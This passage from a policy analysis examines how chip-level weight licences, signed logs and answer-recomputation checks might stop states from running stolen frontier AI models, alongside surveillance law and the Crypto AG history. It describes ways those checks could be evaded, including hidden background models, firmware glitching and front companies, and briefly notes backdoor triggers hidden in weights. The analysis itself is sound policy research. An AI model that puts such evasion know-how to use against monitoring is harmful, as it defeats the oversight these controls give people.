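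H100s already contain counters for operations, memory access and traffic. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because firmware can access them. A finished flexHEG could in principle also enforce a weight licence, because it would run general-purpose programs and have access to the data going into the chip. The difficulties with altered models and the list would remain.

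### Reports and recomputed answers

A chip could keep a signed log of what it loaded instead of refusing to run a model. A log holding only hashes would reveal almost nothing about a lawful customer's model, and the provider could keep it sealed until a court asked for it. If a developer discovered a theft a year after it happened, investigators could search old logs for the stolen file, but they would find only files or layers that had not been altered.

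According to Petrie and Aarne, two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on related records of how developers trained their models. The companies' approach uses software and the confidential computing features of current servers, so it could arrive much sooner than a new chip.

Another check uses the model's answers. The customer names the model it is running and keeps a record of its prompts and answers. An inspector runs a sample of that record through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the results agree. The test has to allow for small differences in results between chips.

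Two methods have done well in tests. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC (2025) stores a compressed summary of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 MB a day for the forty analysts. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) needed only the text. Given 300 tokens from an honestly served model and 300 from one secretly compressed to 4 bits, its score ranked the two correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Both papers tested models much smaller than Kimi K3.

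Recomputing an answer costs no more than producing it, so checking one in a hundred adds at most about 1% to the computing bill. If a customer used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

All this shows that the declared model wrote the declared answers, but not that the chips did nothing else. The forty analysts need only about 13% of a B300 server's output, so a front company could declare an ordinary chatbot and run a second model for the analysts in the background, if the server had enough memory. To rule that out, the inspector would have to account for nearly all of the server's time, which is hard because lawful customers leave their servers idle for long stretches. The inspector would also need to see some of the prompts, which a law firm or hospital would resist and an intelligence agency would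 never allow.

### Chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to the leading designs. Older chips would then continue to matter for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If Nvidia started in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. The hope in 2025 was to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

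Even that estimate is too optimistic for stolen models, because it covers the chips used to develop new models. Running a model takes far fewer chips, and old ones still work. If the H100 and its successors fell to 1% of the world's computing power, a small intelligence unit could still find the 8 to 32 chips it needed.

Updating existing accelerators would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for them that requires occasional authorisation. Nvidia would have to sign it, and the chip's protection against older versions would stop an owner from reverting to them. Owners would still have to install the firmware, but Nvidia could make that a condition of support or partner status. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia did much the same with monitoring for cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

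A separate device in a spare slot could also check the weights. Nvidia already lets other companies' hardware read an accelerator's memory directly, which such a check would need. But confidential computing blocks those reads, so a provider would have to choose between confidential computing and the weight check until Nvidia changed the design.

Location checks, site inspections and contracts that require a log could start within months. Firmware-based licensing might take a year or two, and the other measures still need research.

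### Tampering

How much tampering matters depends on who holds the hardware. An honest provider has no reason to attack its own chips, and a tenant with only a software connection can't open them, so a weight licence might work quite well there. But an honest provider could also agree by contract to run a check in software, so the special chip adds less than it seems to. The chip's main advantage is that it would still work when the customer encrypts everything.

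A friendly host would willingly skip the check, so the hardware has to enforce it. But the host also controls the building where the chips are kept, has time to work on them, and may have access to a state laboratory. If the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, most people can't remove the check. Someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept other firmware by disturbing its power supply during the signature check, unless the designers have guarded against this.

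If somebody opened FlexHEG's secure enclosure, it could either leave evidence of the tampering or destroy the chip's keys and permanently disable the chip. Evidence is enough if inspectors visit and the owner cares what they find. Ansari thinks it is the right standard for treaties, as in nuclear inspections. A state that is already hiding a stolen model presumably won't let inspectors in, so only the destructive version would be much use against it. That version would need a very low rate of false alarms, because each one would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

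### The objections

Chip makers say the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nothing in writing confirms the remark, and Nvidia didn't respond to the outlet that first reported it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says trade groups want the system proven at worldwide scale before anyone may deploy it at scale. The campaigners have the stronger argument on location tracking, but it doesn't carry over to weight licences, which really are untested.

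Security is the stronger objection. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American plan for encrypted telephones to which officials would hold a spare key. Privacy groups opposed it, a researcher found a way around it within about a year, and the government dropped it. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that tracking doesn't require a kill switch, but expiring licences work by switching chips off. The best that supporters of such licences can offer is a design that outsiders can inspect, which is why flexHEG is meant to be open source.

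Privacy advocates have a broader complaint. In a 2011 talk about copyright, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, so in practice the owner gets a machine with monitoring software the owner can't remove. A weight licence fits that description closely. Limiting it to data center chips and very large models would spare almost everyone's own computer, and a log of hashes reveals less than a log of prompts. But a list of who runs which model would still interest competitors and police, and later governments could add new reasons for refusing to run a model.

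Foreign buyers worry about who could disable their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one country having the power to disable their chips, and that this political problem is worse than the technical one. The usual reply is that several governments could share control, but nobody has worked out the details.

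Buyers could also switch to chips without licence checks. These schemes depend on a handful of companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that may change before the research is finished. Huawei's Ascend chips would not carry an American licence check, which would give a state that wanted to run a stolen model another reason to buy them.

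## Would a state trust a stolen model to foreign hardware?

A careful state would keep its military plans and the names of its informants off a rented server. It might still rent one for work that would do little harm if leaked. Most of the danger comes from whoever controls the building that houses the server, so a state that has the chips can avoid much of it by running the model at home.

### What the thief could lose

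| Risk | Operator | Host government | US agencies | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery that the model is stolen | Could examine the file if it had a reason to | Could search the server | Could follow the trail from the theft, or question an American provider | Very unlikely |
| Another party gets a copy | Easy on an ordinary server | Could seize the machine | Could hack the server or ask the host for help | Only with someone else's access to the machine |
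| Prompts reveal intelligence targets | Could read them on an ordinary server | Could order the operator to record them | Could use a legal order, interception or hacking | Only with someone else's access to the machine |
| Tampering with answers | Could alter the software or the weights | Could work through the operator | Could work through the operator or hack the server | Possible in theory, through firmware |
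| Sudden loss of service | At once | At once | Could press the operator or host, or block future chips | Slow, by ending support |

Discovery hurts the thief most if the thief still has access to the developer's network. A developer that learns its model is running in Johor, Malaysia, will investigate how it was stolen, and the thief could lose a bribed employee or hidden access to the network. A stolen model goes out of date quickly, so access to the next model may be worth more than the copy already taken.

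Losing the copy on foreign hardware is less serious because the thief still has the one it stole. The thief loses only its exclusive use of the model, which matters if the developer never released it.

Exposed prompts do lasting damage. The forty analysts from the earlier example would receive about 500 million tokens of answers a year. Anyone reading those answers would learn whom the agency was watching, which documents it had obtained and what it still didn't know.

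Tampering is harder to carry out but also hard to notice. The state could rerun a random sample of questions on a trusted copy at home, which would expose widespread changes. It would probably miss a few well-chosen ones. Suppose a hostile operator alters 20 answers in a year, all on one sensitive subject, and the state rechecks 1% of everything. The chance of catching even one is

*1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18*

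In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said Chinese leaders are acutely aware that an AI system's developers might be able to trigger it. A trigger that a developer hid in the weights before the theft would also work on the thief's own hardware.

Lohn also thinks Beijing may fear relying on foreign technology that others could cut off in a crisis. The state could normally move its model to a new provider within hours, but in a crisis Washington might press every provider at once to drop Chinese customers. The state could then lose its server even if no one knew what it was running.

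### Legal ways to collect the data

| Power | What officials need | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A foreign target believed to be abroad and an intelligence purpose, under procedures a court approves yearly | Communications that US providers handle |
| Title I of FISA | A court order for each target, with probable cause that it is a foreign power or its agent | Electronic surveillance of that target |
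| CLOUD Act | A warrant, with probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime | Data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, in any country |
| Executive Order 12333 | No court order for foreigners abroad | Whatever US agencies can intercept or hack overseas |
| Host-country law | Depends on the country | Providers and buildings on its territory |

Section 702 is the easiest of the American court-supervised powers to use against foreigners. Agencies choose a target by phone number or email address and require the provider to hand over the target's communications. The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies wouldn't recognize a front company's new email address until somebody linked it to a suspect. But they could find that link in the communications of the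 officer who arranged the rental, if that officer was already a target.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until their own expiry dates. The court approved the latest yearlong certification on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, so collection can continue until March 2027. A provider that refused to cooperate before then would probably lose in court. Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ruled that the instructions Yahoo had received were still valid.

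Congress may restore the law before then. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's count, information from section 702 underlies over 60% of the president's daily briefing. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law this year, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want major reforms first. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill. The main reform under discussion, a warrant requirement, would protect only Americans' communications, so it would make no difference to a foreign agency with a stolen model.

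If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target after March. A ministry's front company could qualify as an agent of a foreign power, but investigators would need evidence of the connection first. FISA has an exception for technical intelligence from property that a foreign power "openly and exclusively" controls, but a government does not openly control a server that its front company rents in a shared data center.

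The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that American companies must provide data they control wherever they keep it, though a court may excuse them if foreign law forbids it. The statutory text quoted by Bitkower and Orpett covers customer records as well as the contents of communications. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, so the theft of a model could justify a warrant once investigators had a good lead.

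A foreign provider's American subsidiary can receive a warrant too, but only for data the subsidiary itself controls, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2019). An American warrant probably can't reach a Malaysian company with no American business.

The Malaysian government can reach that company directly. Its Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand passwords and decryption codes during a search. A provider that never had the customer's keys can't supply them, and the front company's director may have left the country.

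### Leaving the cloud open in order to watch it

Tan suggests that Washington may have left cloud access unregulated for a strategic reason. Because FISA lets the government collect data from American providers, Chinese companies that rent from them might reveal how advanced their AI is. He calls the value of this intelligence an open question. An opinion piece in DC Journal argues that auditable clouds let providers log what users do and cut off rule-breakers, which nobody can do with chips shipped to places with little oversight.

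Tan infers that this is "most likely" why Chinese companies prefer third countries. The guess is reasonable, but he has no direct evidence of their motives. Cheap electricity, available chips and short distances would also explain why they rent in Malaysia. He adds that much less is known about Chinese rentals inside the United States, so the preference may be weaker than it looks. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the total rented there unknown and estimates that even a modest share of US cloud computing could raise China's AI computing power by more than 60%.

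The reasoning fits an intelligence agency better than Alibaba, because the agency has more to hide. But using servers outside the United States protects the agency less than it might expect. American agencies generally need authority under FISA to collect from a server in Virginia. They can hack a foreigner's server in Johor under Executive Order 12333 without court approval, and the expiry of section 702 doesn't affect that.

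If American agencies found a stolen model in use, they might decide to watch it. Reading the questions a foreign intelligence service asked it each day could be more useful than shutting down one server that the thief could replace within hours. Months without trouble would therefore be poor evidence to the thief that nobody had noticed. The agencies would face a harder choice if the model was helping to hack American hospitals.

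### Crypto AG

States have trusted a rival's equipment before. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. They rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages, and more than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The agencies learned of planned coups in South America and passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. The BND left in 1993, but the CIA kept the company until 2018.

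Buyers trusted Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral. But the Swiss foreign intelligence service found out in 1993 who owned the company. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a parliamentary inquiry, the service then collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the machines' encryption itself, and later got lasting access to this knowledge with American consent. Only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it.

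A state renting servers in Malaysia or the Gulf faces a similar problem. It can't easily find out who controls its provider, just as the provider can't easily find out who controls a front company. It also can't rely on a host government's public neutrality, because the host's intelligence services may be monitoring the servers and may not have told their ministers.

A rented server could expose more than a Crypto AG machine did. The machines were in the customers' own offices and handled finished messages, which the agencies still had to intercept. On an ordinary rented server, the questions, source documents and draft answers pass through one building that someone else controls. But Crypto AG dominated a small market, while hundreds of places rent out servers. There is no public evidence that an intelligence agency secretly owns any of them.

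The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the states most capable of stealing a frontier model are among those that have historically been most careful about foreign equipment. Other states were less careful. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of espionage and held him for nine months, but soon went back to buying the machines, according to the CIA's internal history as the Washington Post reported it in 2020. A state with no good alternative may use equipment it already distrusts.

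### Why a state might rent anyway

Plenty of government work isn't secret. A ministry could use the model to translate foreign newspapers, summarise scientific papers or modernise its tax software, and an eavesdropper would learn almost nothing useful.

The state could also deny involvement. Investigators who found the model would first find a front company, and after more than two years of inquiries into Megaspeed, officials still haven't publicly settled who controls it. Deniability would limit the diplomatic damage, but it wouldn't undo the exposure if someone had already read an analyst's questions to the model.

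Confidential computing would lower the risk further by keeping out curious employees and most hackers, but it would not stop an owner determined to open the machine. A state might accept that for moderately sensitive work.

### Which uses fit

| Use | What an eavesdropper would learn | If the service stopped | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Customers' questions, few of them state secrets | Customers leave | Poor, because the developer can test the model |
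| Code writing | The software and its weak points | Delays | Good for ordinary software, poor for weapons |
| Influence work | Themes and false identities before they appear | Late posts | Good, though a free model may do |
| Hacking operations | Victims, stolen passwords and methods | An intrusion may fail halfway | Fair for short operations, poor for long ones |
| Military planning | Intentions, timing and weaknesses | Worst in a crisis, when a cut-off is likeliest | Very poor |

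A commercial service would handle customers' prompts rather than the state's own, which makes it look like the safest choice. But a state would have to be fairly indifferent to discovery to run one, because the service has to be public to attract customers and needs hundreds of servers or more to serve a country. Once the model was discovered, the state would be relying on foreign providers who knew they were hosting a famous stolen model.

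A state may have little reason to use a stolen model for code and influence work. Kimi K3 is free and legal to download, and open models do nearly as well as a stolen one on most of the tasks that are safest for a state to run on a foreign server.

Hacking is the main exception, because a small advantage in skill can decide whether an intrusion succeeds. State hackers already rent foreign servers to relay their attacks, which is normal for them and helps hide their location. But a relay stores little, while a server running hacking agents stores everything the agents have read inside the victim's network, and an agency watching it could warn the victims the same day. That risk is tolerable for a week-long operation but would be far too great for one meant to stay hidden in a power grid for years.

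### Running it at home

A server in the state's own building can work without an internet connection, which a rented one can't. That removes most ways for outsiders to read the prompts or cut off the service. The state still has to trust the chips, and Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. But a backdoor is much less useful on a machine that nobody outside can contact.

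China has enough chips to run a stolen model for a small intelligence unit, which needs only one or two servers, even though King projects that the country's total AI computing power in 2026 will be less than 5% of America's. Lohn reports that Washington has opened the way for H200 sales to China, but that the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the H200 policy helps Chinese companies in the short term but doesn't seem to be changing China's drive to build its own chips. A ministry that wanted a few Huawei servers could presumably get them ahead of other buyers.

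Russia, Iran and North Korea would have to rely on older, stockpiled or smuggled chips. For a small unit, that may still be better than renting. A server with eight B300s rents for $760,000 a year, so a state could pay a smuggler $1.5 million for one and recover the money in about two years, excluding electricity and staff. Smuggling one server is also much easier than smuggling a hundred.

Renting makes more sense when the state needs many chips for a short time. Renting the 143 servers needed to run a thousand agents would cost about $9 million for a month. Buying them would cost far more and take perhaps a year of smuggling, and most would sit idle afterward. Renting also suits a state that wants the newest chips, or wants its hacking traffic to come from somewhere else.

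A state with some chips of its own would most likely keep secret work at home and send the rest abroad. It would then depend on its staff to sort each question correctly. If the forty analysts each ask 50 questions a day, they ask about 500,000 a year. If they wrongly sent one in a thousand abroad, the foreign server would receive about 500 secret questions a year.
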